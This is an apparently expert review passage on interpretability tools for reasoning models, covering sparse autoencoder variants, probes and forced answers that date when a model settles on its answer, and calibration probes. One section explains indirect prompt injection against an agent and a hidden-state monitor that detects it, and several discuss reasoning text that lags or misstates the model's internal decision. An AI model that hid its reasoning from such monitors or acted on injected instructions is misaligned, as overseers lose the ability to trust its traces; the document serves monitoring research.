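An attention layer builds the predictable part pₜ from earlier hidden states, and an ordinary sparse encoder describes the new part nₜ. Because the attention layer also uses the current state to choose which earlier states to draw on, pₜ is what the context can account for once the current state is known, not a true forecast.

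To test the division on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers split sequences of hidden states into a slow-changing and a fast-changing component with equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one. A standard SAE scored 0.35 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were much more alike for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Comparing the codes across a reasoning trace in the same way might show where the model moves from one step to another.

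Some evidence suggests that the model uses this information. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma a long random walk around a small network of everyday words, from which it could infer which words were neighbours. They then replaced the predictable code at the last token with the code for another word in the network. For four of the nine words, the model's predictions changed as the network implied. The same edit with ordinary SAE codes never worked.

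The drawback is that pₜ isn't sparse. When Luo and colleagues trained the design, the combined code had about 2,700 active features per token on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma. A researcher can compare such codes between tokens, but can't get a short list of concepts from them. The attention layer also had more than a billion parameters, which is a lot for a tool that reads a model of about two billion. Lubana and colleagues report that the design explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a good ordinary SAE, but Luo and colleagues measured 62% on Gemma, against 73% for an ordinary SAE. Luo and colleagues trained on half as many tokens, which might account for some of the gap.

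### A timescale for every feature

Both designs fix in advance which part of the code should change slowly. Luo and colleagues wanted this to be learned during training, so they first checked whether ordinary SAE features differ in how long they last. They measured how much later hidden states still pointed in a feature's direction after it had been active, both in natural documents and in a shuffled control that joined sentences from different documents.

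The signal decayed roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in shuffled ones. On these fits, the signal 512 tokens later would be 14% of its value at the next token in a natural document, but only 0.4% in a shuffled one. A document's continuing subject therefore seems to sustain the signal more than a single sentence can.

A Persistent SAE gives each feature a running state h:

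hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ.

Here aₜ is the feature's strength according to the current token alone. The SAE reconstructs the hidden state from h instead of a, and training sets a separate λ for each of the 16,384 features. A feature's λ rises if carrying the feature forward improves the reconstruction of later tokens; otherwise it falls, and the feature behaves like an ordinary one. Luo and colleagues capped λ at 0.999 so that no feature could accumulate indefinitely.

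When a feature stops receiving new activations, its state is multiplied by λ at every token. The half-life is the number of tokens n for which λⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln λ.

| λ | Half-life in tokens | Left after 256 tokens | Left after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (median for Pythia-160M) | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 (slowest Pythia example) | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 (slowest Gemma example) | 8 | 0% | 0% |
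| 0.99 | 69 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.999 (the cap) | 693 | 77% | 0.7% |

The training sequences were 256 tokens long, so a feature at the cap would still retain 77% of an early activation when the sequence ended. Training on sequences this short can provide little information about features that last longer. Even a feature at the cap would retain almost nothing of an early activation by the end of a 5,000-token reasoning trace.

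The cap hardly matters in practice because the learned values are far below it. On Pythia-160M, 95% of features had a λ below about 0.44, which means a half-life of less than one token. The slowest examples that Luo and colleagues list have half-lives of two tokens on Pythia and eight on Gemma-2-2B. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 tokens to 512 raised the median λ on Pythia only from 0.12 to 0.15. Larger models had somewhat slower features, but on Pythia-12B, the largest tested, 95% of features still had half-lives below 1.5 tokens.

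Signals can last for hundreds of tokens despite these half-lives, probably because the language model itself carries most of the information forward. Attention brings earlier context into each new hidden state, so an SAE can read it there again and gains little by remembering it. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Luo and colleagues let an ordinary SAE add its feature activations from the previous token to its reconstruction. This removed less than 1% of the remaining error on both models.

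Adding the running state did little harm to reconstruction. Persistent SAEs explained 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma, against 94% and 73% for ordinary SAEs. This comparison favored persistent SAEs, because the running state has roughly 500 non-zero features and an ordinary code has only about 20. When only the 20 largest entries in the running state were kept, the persistent SAE explained 69% of the variance on Gemma, against 72% for the ordinary SAE.

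The learned timescales are useful for choosing features. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the subject at each token. On Gemma, the slowest 1% of features gave an AUROC of 80%, compared with 56% for a random 1% and 83% for the whole dictionary. Applying the same running average to an ordinary SAE, with λ fixed at 0.9, gave 91% when the probe could use every feature. The reconstruction was poor, explaining at most 33% of the variance, but monitoring doesn't require reconstruction. A fixed average may therefore be enough for monitoring, while a learned λ helps in choosing a small set of features to inspect.

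### Detecting a prompt injection hundreds of tokens later

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may act on them much later. Luo and colleagues used records of an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct doing banking, travel and office tasks. They kept only failed attacks, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing a suspicious payment.

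The researchers then ran each record through Gemma-2-2B, which served as an outside monitor. They trained linear probes on its features at the last token of the untrusted passage and applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later. Probes on ordinary SAE features and on the Persistent SAE's fast features detected injections best at the passage itself, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. The slow features, the 1% with the highest λ, kept a clearer signal.

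Luo and colleagues propose that this signal comes partly from the carried state and partly from renewed activation of the same features. With λ = 0.92, less than a trillionth of the original activation would remain after 350 tokens, and even λ = 0.99 would leave only 3%. Unless some of the slow features have a λ far above the listed examples, nearly all of the signal must come from renewed activation. In that case, the experiment is evidence that Gemma's own hidden states continue to reflect the injection, not that the slow features store it.

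It is less clear that a monitor needs slow features for this. A monitor that runs at every token could detect the injection when it appears and keep its highest score. The more interesting comparison would be with an ordinary probe, using its maximum score across tokens.

Luo and colleagues also intervened on the monitor. They stopped each record at various distances from the untrusted passage and asked Gemma whether to flag it. At the last token of the question, they added or subtracted a direction built from 128 features, scaled to 10% of the hidden state's length. The direction from slow features had the largest and most consistent effect, and pushed the answer towards "yes" when added. Directions from ordinary SAEs had small or reversed effects. The slow direction therefore influences Gemma's judgement, but Gemma doesn't use the running state h, which exists only inside the SAE. The experiment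 also didn't change anything in the Llama agent, so it can't show what made that agent resist the attacks.

### One set of features for a whole turn

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the average hidden state of all the tokens in one turn of a conversation. Averaging largely cancels out details that vary from word to word but preserves what is present at many tokens, such as the topic, the tone or the model's persona. Each turn then has about 128 active features, whatever its length. The paper suggests that the same averaging could help tools that describe hidden states in words.

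Der and colleagues trained their main SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with about 1.6 million assistant turns from real chats. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The turn-averaged SAE produced features for wrong answers to such puzzles and for confident mistakes about numbers. The top features of a per-token SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, and none indicated an error. The researchers chose this example by hand because it showed the contrast well.

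They also ran two larger tests on 2,000 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In the first, the judge read a list of feature descriptions and had to pick the matching turn out of ten. It was right 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% of the time with per-token features ranked by their highest activation. Descriptions of per-token features often include the exact words in a turn, which makes the turn easy to recognise. In the second, the judge read a detailed summary of the turn and decided which of two feature lists described it more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time, though the figure is 77% in Anthropic's shorter account of the work.

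The size of this preference depends on the judge. When the researchers wrote the opening of Sonnet's reply for it, a common way to get a fixed format, the preference fell to 50.6%, about chance. Three other set-ups, including two with a smaller Claude model, gave between 68% and 84%. Turn averaging also scored higher on a separate measure of how closely the feature descriptions matched the summary (0.663 against 0.617). It seems safe to conclude that turn-averaged features describe a turn more fully, but how much more is unclear.

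Anthropic reports that the improvement holds for turns 150 times longer than the average in training, which would cover most reasoning traces. The evidence is limited to two documents of 26,920 and 30,023 tokens, which Der and colleagues picked from about 50 and assessed by reading the feature lists. For a research paper on rendering grass, the turn-averaged list included computer graphics, unlike the per-token list. Both documents keep to one broad subject throughout, which is the easiest case for an average.

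### What an average loses when the state changes

Most experiments with the four designs used ordinary documents, stories and chats, and the models were Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B or Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, none of which is a reasoning model. A reasoning trace is often less stable than these texts. The model may adopt an answer, drop it and adopt another within a single turn.

Suppose a model favours answer A for the first 2,500 tokens of a trace and answer B for the next 2,500. If a feature for A has a strength of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, its mean is 0.5. The mean would be the same if the model had favoured B first and then A, or had leaned weakly towards A throughout. The mean therefore can't show whether the model switched answers or which one it favoured last. A brief period of doubt would also barely change the mean, as with the mean of a probe's scores.

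Running the turn-averaged SAE on single tokens doesn't recover the lost detail. Its squared error averaged 1.8 times the squared length of the hidden states, while an output of all zeros would have scored 1. So Der and colleagues also tried a nested SAE, in which half of the dictionary learns to reconstruct the mean and the whole dictionary reconstructs each token. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, close to the per-token SAE's 0.162, so it can show when a feature is active. But its features described whole turns less completely, and they won only 31.5% of the judge's comparisons even when ranked by the better of two methods.

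Averaging over shorter spans keeps some of the order. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the mean hidden state of chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, using Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% represented a concept rather than particular wording, compared with 17.2% for a per-token SAE. When the researchers rewrote passages to describe backtracking without its usual words, the chunk-based feature detected 66% of the passages, while per-token and Temporal SAEs detected fewer than 5%. The Temporal SAE did best on the original wording across five kinds of reasoning, which suggests that it missed the rewritten passages because it depends more on the words.

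A fixed-length chunk can still span a change of direction in the reasoning. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead split worked solutions into steps at punctuation or line breaks and give each step its own sparse code. A decoder has to reconstruct each step from its code and the earlier steps, so the code only has to hold what the step adds. For example, if a step copies a number from the previous line, the code needs to indicate which number to copy, but not its value.

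Yang and colleagues built two versions, from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. On school word problems, probes on the codes judged whether steps were correct with 79% and 81% accuracy, compared with 74% for a per-token SAE and 70% for a naive baseline. On harder competition problems, the per-token SAE did slightly better, with 87% against 83% and 86%. Yang and colleagues infer that language models have partial information about whether a step is correct before they write it, but the experiment doesn't support the claim about timing, because the encoder receives the finished step. The encoder is also a separate language model trained for this purpose, so the codes show what it can infer from the text, which may differ from what the original model computed while writing it.

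## When has the model settled on its answer, and does the text show it?

To find out when a model reaches its answer, researchers take a reading of its internal state at every step of the trace instead of averaging over the trace. They also compare these readings with the text to see whether the model reaches the answer before writing it. If it does both at token 200, the text shows the answer as soon as the model reaches it.

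### Three ways to date an answer

A probe can estimate from the hidden states when the model settled on its answer. The attention probe that Boppana and colleagues trained on R1 gives a probability for each of the four options at every point in the trace. However, it uses only one layer and finds only what a small classifier can extract.

Forced answering cuts the reasoning trace short and makes the model answer immediately. With R1, the researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, opened an answer field, and compared the model's scores for the letters A to D. The model can use all its layers and its whole attention cache to answer, and it computes a little more while processing the inserted tokens. The method therefore measures what the model could answer if it stopped at that point. This may overstate what the model had already worked out, or understate it, because the model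 rarely has to answer in the middle of a thought.

A text monitor is a second language model that reads only the question and the trace so far. Boppana and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which option the first model would finally choose. They instructed it not to solve the question itself, not to treat the mention of an option as a preference, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear direction.

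These instructions make the monitor cautious, whereas the probe and the forced answer always name an option and are sometimes right by luck. If an abstention counts as a miss, this difference accounts for part of any gap between the monitor and the other two methods. For example, a trace that leans towards option B without stating it outright could count as a success for the probe and a failure for the monitor.

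### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. They measure this as the gap between the internal readouts and the text monitor. They tested R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 mostly factual subjects, and on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three improved gradually.

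The researchers measured the gap by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the length of the trace and averaging the difference in slope. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 during a trace while the monitor's rises from 0.40 to 0.90. The average slopes are then 0.1 and 0.5 per trace, and the performativity rate is the difference between them, 0.4.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
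|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the text and the internal readout improved at the same speed, but one could still be ahead of the other. For example, a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would produce a rate of zero. R1 had some information about its answers at the start of the GPQA-Diamond traces, because the probe and the forced answer were both wrong only 40% of the time at that point. Two independent random guesses among four options would both be wrong 56% of the time.

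In one trace, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant, and the probe gave one option more than 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. The probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces. Another question was about a print statement that works in Python 2 but not in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer had risen to 90% when R1 noticed at step 38 that the question specified Python 3. The text and the probe then both switched to a different answer.

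Larger models settled on their answers earlier. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe on MMLU-Redux was right 55% of the time for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for the full model. The smallest model's probe stayed near chance at the start and improved sharply only in the second half, probably because a small model can recall fewer answers directly and has to work more of them out. The figures for the 14- and 32-billion models are rough because many of their probes failed, possibly through unstable training.

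### The commitment boundary

A rate averaged over many traces doesn't show when the model settled on its answer in any one of them. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each trace after every sentence and forced an answer with the words "Therefore, the final answer is". They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond.

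Their step confidence pᵢ is the probability of the most likely first token of the forced answer after i sentences. They compare it with a threshold halfway between the confidence without any reasoning, p₀, and the confidence after the full trace, pₙ:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀).

Below τ, the model has no guess. Above τ, it has a final guess if the forced answer matches the answer it gives after the full trace, and a passing guess otherwise. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

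Here is an invented trace for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5?" The threshold is 0.30 + ½(0.98 − 0.30) = 0.64.

| Sentence just written | Forced answer | Top token's probability | Probability of "60" | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | No guess |
| 1. Fifty of them are even. | 50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | No guess |
| 2. Twenty are multiples of 5. | 70 | 0.40 | 0.15 | No guess |
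| 3. That makes 70. | 70 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Passing guess |
| 4. But this counts multiples of 10 twice. | 60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | No guess |
| 5. There are ten of those, so the total is 60. | 60 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Final guess |
| 6. Check: 1 to 10 has six, and there are ten such blocks. | 60 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Final guess |

The model settles at sentence 5, and the check in sentence 6 changes nothing. But the top token's probability rises most at sentence 3 (by 0.55), where the model is wrong, while the probability of "60" rises most at sentence 5 (by 0.53). The paper's main text defines confidence by the top token, whereas an appendix uses the first token of the final answer. The appendix's definition is safer for finding when the model settled on that answer. The choice of definition probably had little effect on the results, since nearly all the forced answers after the measured boundary matched the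 final one.

Across 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually reaches its answer in a single sentence. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

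The wording of a trace doesn't show where the model settles on its answer. Sentences that opened with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after that point as before it. Trace length is a little more informative. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b traces with a temporary guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without one. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to reach the same wrong answers along the way, so temporary guesses seem to reflect something about the problem.

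These results apply to a selected group of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every remaining trace therefore contains a substantial rise in confidence, though the rise could have been spread over thirty sentences. The selection also removes questions whose answers the model knows from the start, which are the clearest cases of performative reasoning. They also dropped traces where two different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420. Those made up about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's on AIME.

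In a further test on AIME traces from gpt-oss-20b, they changed randomly chosen numbers by up to 5 in either direction and then forced the model to answer. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. When they altered half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

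This comparison is uneven because the researchers left the decisive earlier text intact when they corrupted the later text, but deleted the later text when they corrupted the earlier text. The second test therefore left the model with no clean statement of the result. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier text and keep the later text, which may restate the answer. Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text also changed 28% of the answers, so that text had some influence. The stronger evidence for the boundary is that the uncorrupted text up to that point was always enough to reproduce the final answer.

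Finding the boundary this way requires a forced answer for every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe on MATH-500 to predict the three stages from the hidden states at the ends of sentences. The probe raises an alarm once it has predicted a final guess twice in a row. On new MATH-500 problems, they report detection rates of 98% for Qwen3-14B, 92% for gpt-oss-20b and 62% for Gemma 4. They define a detection as an alarm within two steps of the boundary, but the rates of detections, early alarms and misses add up to about 100%, so later alarms seem to count as detections too. The probe is better at recognising that the model has passed the boundary than at locating it. It identified the exact sentence in only 4% to 27% of traces, and its median delay was 9% to 30% of the trace.

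### Comparing the readout and the text step by step

The logit lens needs neither a trained probe nor extra runs. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it at the end of each reasoning step and labels the model as committed if the lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. The paper labels the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer has appeared anywhere in it. The two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven benchmarks.

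Both labels are crude. A model that has settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted, and a trace that mentions the correct option only to reject it counts as having reached the answer. The results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also suggest a problem with the measurement. Agreement was about 90% for four models and between 13% and 25% for the other five. For Qwen2.5, it was 90% at 7 billion parameters, 19% at 14 billion and 90% at 32 billion. A difference in how the models format their answers seems a more likely cause than a difference in how they reason.

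Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five types.

| Type | What the detector looks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The labels disagree and the readout barely moves | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The readout moves sharply but the text's label doesn't change | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The labels disagree and the readout is confident | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without a correction in the text | 5.2% |
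| Premature convergence | The readout reaches the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

The types overlap, and the scores for contradictory states and premature convergence were almost interchangeable (r = 0.94). Li and colleagues interpret confabulated steps as text written after the model has committed to an answer, but their rule doesn't require commitment. If the text has mentioned the correct answer but the lens keeps giving it a low probability, the step counts as confabulated because the labels disagree and the readout is flat. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence. Gemma 3 27B compresses its output scores, and all of its mismatches were classified as confabulated. The 58% figure therefore doesn't measure how much reasoning comes after a decision.

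A smaller sample fits their interpretation better. In 314 traces with 1,704 confabulated steps, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.85 and the committed answer never changed. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps with text from another trace, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. They also cut each trace at the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable and forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than with a cut at a random step, but a random cut was bound to look worse because of how they chose the confabulated step. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and it vanished on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

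Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with R1-distilled versions of the same architecture. After distillation, agreement between readout and text was nearly unchanged at 7 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and 10.6 points lower at 32 billion. Excluding MMLU-Pro reduces the drop at 32 billion to 1.2 points. The mix of mismatches changed more. At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% and contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor that checks only for padding after the answer would therefore miss many of the distilled model's mismatches.

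### Task difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on how hard the task is. Scalena and colleagues argue that the model family matters more. Li and colleagues find larger differences between benchmarks than between models.

The R1 and GPT-OSS results support both explanations. The performativity rate was lower on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU-Redux, by 0.405 for R1 and 0.208 for GPT-OSS. The two models' rates also differed by 0.215 on GPQA-Diamond, though they were almost equal on MMLU-Redux.

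The boundary's position differs greatly between model families, since Gemma's latest average (23%) is well before gpt-oss-20b's earliest (43%). However, a percentage position depends on how much the model writes after the boundary. If two models each need 500 tokens to find an answer, and one then checks it for 500 tokens and the other for 2,000, their boundaries are at 50% and 20%. Dropping the questions that a model can answer without reasoning also narrows the range of difficulty, which limits how much difficulty can affect the positions.

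Results on ProsQA, a graph-planning task, seem to conflict with the idea that tasks that require reasoning produce faithful traces. Models were almost never right on ProsQA without written reasoning and were right more than 94% of the time with it, so if the idea holds, the logit-lens readout and the text should agree closely. Their agreement averaged only 27%, the lowest of the seven benchmarks, compared with 78% on GPQA-Diamond. Either the difficulty explanation has a large exception, or the logit-lens method works badly on this task.

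The most plausible reconciliation is that how hard a question is for a particular model determines whether the model has an answer at the start, while its training determines how long it keeps writing once it has one. To test this, one could grade questions by how often each model solves them without reasoning, keep the easy ones, and separately count the tokens the model writes before and after it settles on an answer.

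### A first guess or a decision?

An early readout that matches the final answer may reflect only a first guess that is usually right. R1 answers most MMLU-Redux questions correctly, so anything in its hidden states that marks the most plausible option will also predict its final choice. This probe is well calibrated, so when it gives an answer 90% probability, about one trace in ten ends with a different answer, as happened with the Python question.

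A readout may also reflect the word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed its hidden states at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. One probe predicted which candidate the model would name next with 96.6% accuracy, against 23.4% by chance. Another probe of the same design predicted the final answer from the same hidden states with 22.1% accuracy, against 18.6% by chance. Accuracy in predicting the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after.

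This problem is most serious for methods that read one token at a time, such as the logit lens. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-14B derived that an expression was at least 16, and the lens gave the answer a probability of 0. One step later, the model wrote that the minimum was 16, and the probability rose to 1. The lens seems to have detected the statement of the answer rather than the inference behind it.

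It is less likely to explain the results for R1. On the puzzles, a probe found no sign of the final answer before Qwen began to write, so there may have been no early answer to find. When Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on MMLU with an attention probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. The reason for the reversal is unknown because they changed the model, the task and the probe, but the second set-up is much closer to the one used with R1.

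Forced answers can mislead too. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) forced answers throughout traces in which versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct added four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the correct sum before any reasoning, but their accuracy fell sharply as the written calculation began and recovered only near the end. Dalton counted a model as committed once its forced answer was correct and stayed correct at every later point. At most 18.8% of traces had reached this stage by halfway, whichever models wrote the trace and gave the answer.

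The models may still have had the answer despite the drop. A person interrupted while adding a column of figures might also give a partial result. Forced answering can therefore make a model seem to settle on its answer later than it did, as well as earlier. Something similar may have happened with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1, whose forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Scalena and colleagues couldn't have seen this pattern, because they excluded traces where the model was right at the start.

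Changing the early state gives more direct evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from hidden states whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Steering the hidden states along the direction used for prediction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The early state therefore influences the decision, at least in some models, but it may be a strong inclination that later reasoning could overturn.

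An unchanged answer also doesn't show that a check was pointless. Suppose a model's first answer is right in 90 of 100 traces, and checking corrects half of the errors without spoiling any correct answers. Checking then raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. The answer stays the same in the other 95 traces, but nobody could have known in advance which ones those would be. Scalena and colleagues also warn that text after the boundary may have uses that a forced answer doesn't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions.

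### What it costs to stop early

Stopping the model once a probe is confident tests whether the probe can identify in advance the reasoning that the model could skip. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (The paper's abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively.) The lost 3% is a rough estimate of how much the skipped text would have added to accuracy. For GPT-OSS, the same method was less reliable on GPQA-Diamond because the probe, trained only on MMLU-Redux, was overconfident there.

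Scalena and colleagues used the probe to stop the model's reasoning, then let the model give the answer itself. On MATH-500, where gpt-oss-20b was right 80% of the time with full traces, stopping at the first sentence classified as a final guess saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of that accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Some of the lost accuracy comes from stopping before the boundary, so the loss doesn't prove that the text after the boundary was useful. The same probe also worked on other tasks, saving 25% of the tokens on AIME, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and only 6% on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The 55% saving reported in the abstract matches the median for Gemma 4 on MATH-500, the setting where the probe missed the boundary in a quarter of traces.

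Developers could also train models to write less performative text. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe to filter traces during reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its measure of performativity fell from 0.267 to 0.076. On MMLU-Redux, where R1 had seemed so performative, the measure was only 0.016 to begin with and fell to 0.008. The effect on accuracy is unclear. The best LiveCodeBench score during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final model solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without the filter.

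## Does the model track whether it is right and how far it has got?

When a model settles on a wrong answer, its hidden states may reflect the error. Researchers have trained probes to estimate the chance that the answer just written is right, the chance that the trace will end in a right answer, and the share of the trace already written. The three can differ widely. Suppose a model wrongly writes "that makes 70" halfway through a trace and later corrects the total to 60. At the halfway point, ideal probes would estimate that 70 has almost no chance of being right, that the trace has a high chance of ending in a right answer if the model usually catches this mistake, and that 50% of the trace is written.

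The chance that a model is right also depends on whether it is estimated before or after the reasoning. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that beforehand it is the chance that the model will solve the question on a given attempt, while afterwards it is the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a question in six of ten attempts, the best possible confidence before each attempt is 0.6, but afterwards it is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the other four.

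### What calibration error measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by their confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|.

A probe might score 100 answers, giving 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.3. If 45 of the 60 are right (75%) and 14 of the 40 are right (35%), the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

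A probe can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. Since 59% of the answers are right, a probe that gave every answer a confidence of 0.59 would have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 50%, against 70% for the first probe. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower scores are better, and the first probe scores 0.218 against 0.242 for the constant one.

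### Is the answer just written right?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge whether the answers a model writes as it reasons are correct. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find any answer in each chunk and check it against the correct one, and merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe, a small neural network, read the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token. In many cases the best version had no hidden layer, which makes it a linear probe.

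They tested QwQ-32B and five R1-distilled models on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. When the training and test questions came from the same source, the ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The table gives the AUROC and ECE for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
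|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82%, 0.05 | 80%, 0.08 | 69%, 0.25 | 56%, 0.10 |
| MATH | 83%, 0.04 | 84%, 0.03 | 76%, 0.28 | 63%, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 77%, 0.17 | 74%, 0.19 | 81%, 0.31 | 67%, 0.07 |

A probe trained on AIME had an AUROC of 80% and an ECE of 0.10 on that dataset. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers just as well, but its probabilities were far off. Different success rates may explain some of these calibration failures. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, compared with 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH would overestimate how often AIME answers are right. But the rate on KnowLogic was 44%, fairly close to AIME's, so some other difference must also have contributed to the KnowLogic probe's errors. That probe was also weak on its own dataset, where its Brier score was 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 that a constant guess would get.

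Probes could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before it appeared. On MATH, the probe for the Llama model was about 65%, 69% and 74% accurate at 10%, 50% and 95% of the way through a chunk, and 79% accurate at the end. These accuracies mean little by themselves, because calling every answer correct would have been about 77% accurate. The AUROC also rose towards the end, which is better evidence that the signal grows as the answer approaches.

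In an early-exit test on MATH, the researchers ended the trace at the first answer to which the probe gave a high enough probability. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% without reducing accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

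Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but don't make full use of it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because a probe can decode information that the model may have no way to use. (Steering along a confidence direction can change how often a model backtracks, but directions that predict correctness may have little effect when steered.)

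### Will the trace end in a right answer?

A probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly without detecting anything about its reasoning. If the probe recognises easy questions, which the model usually solves, it will score well even before the model starts reasoning.

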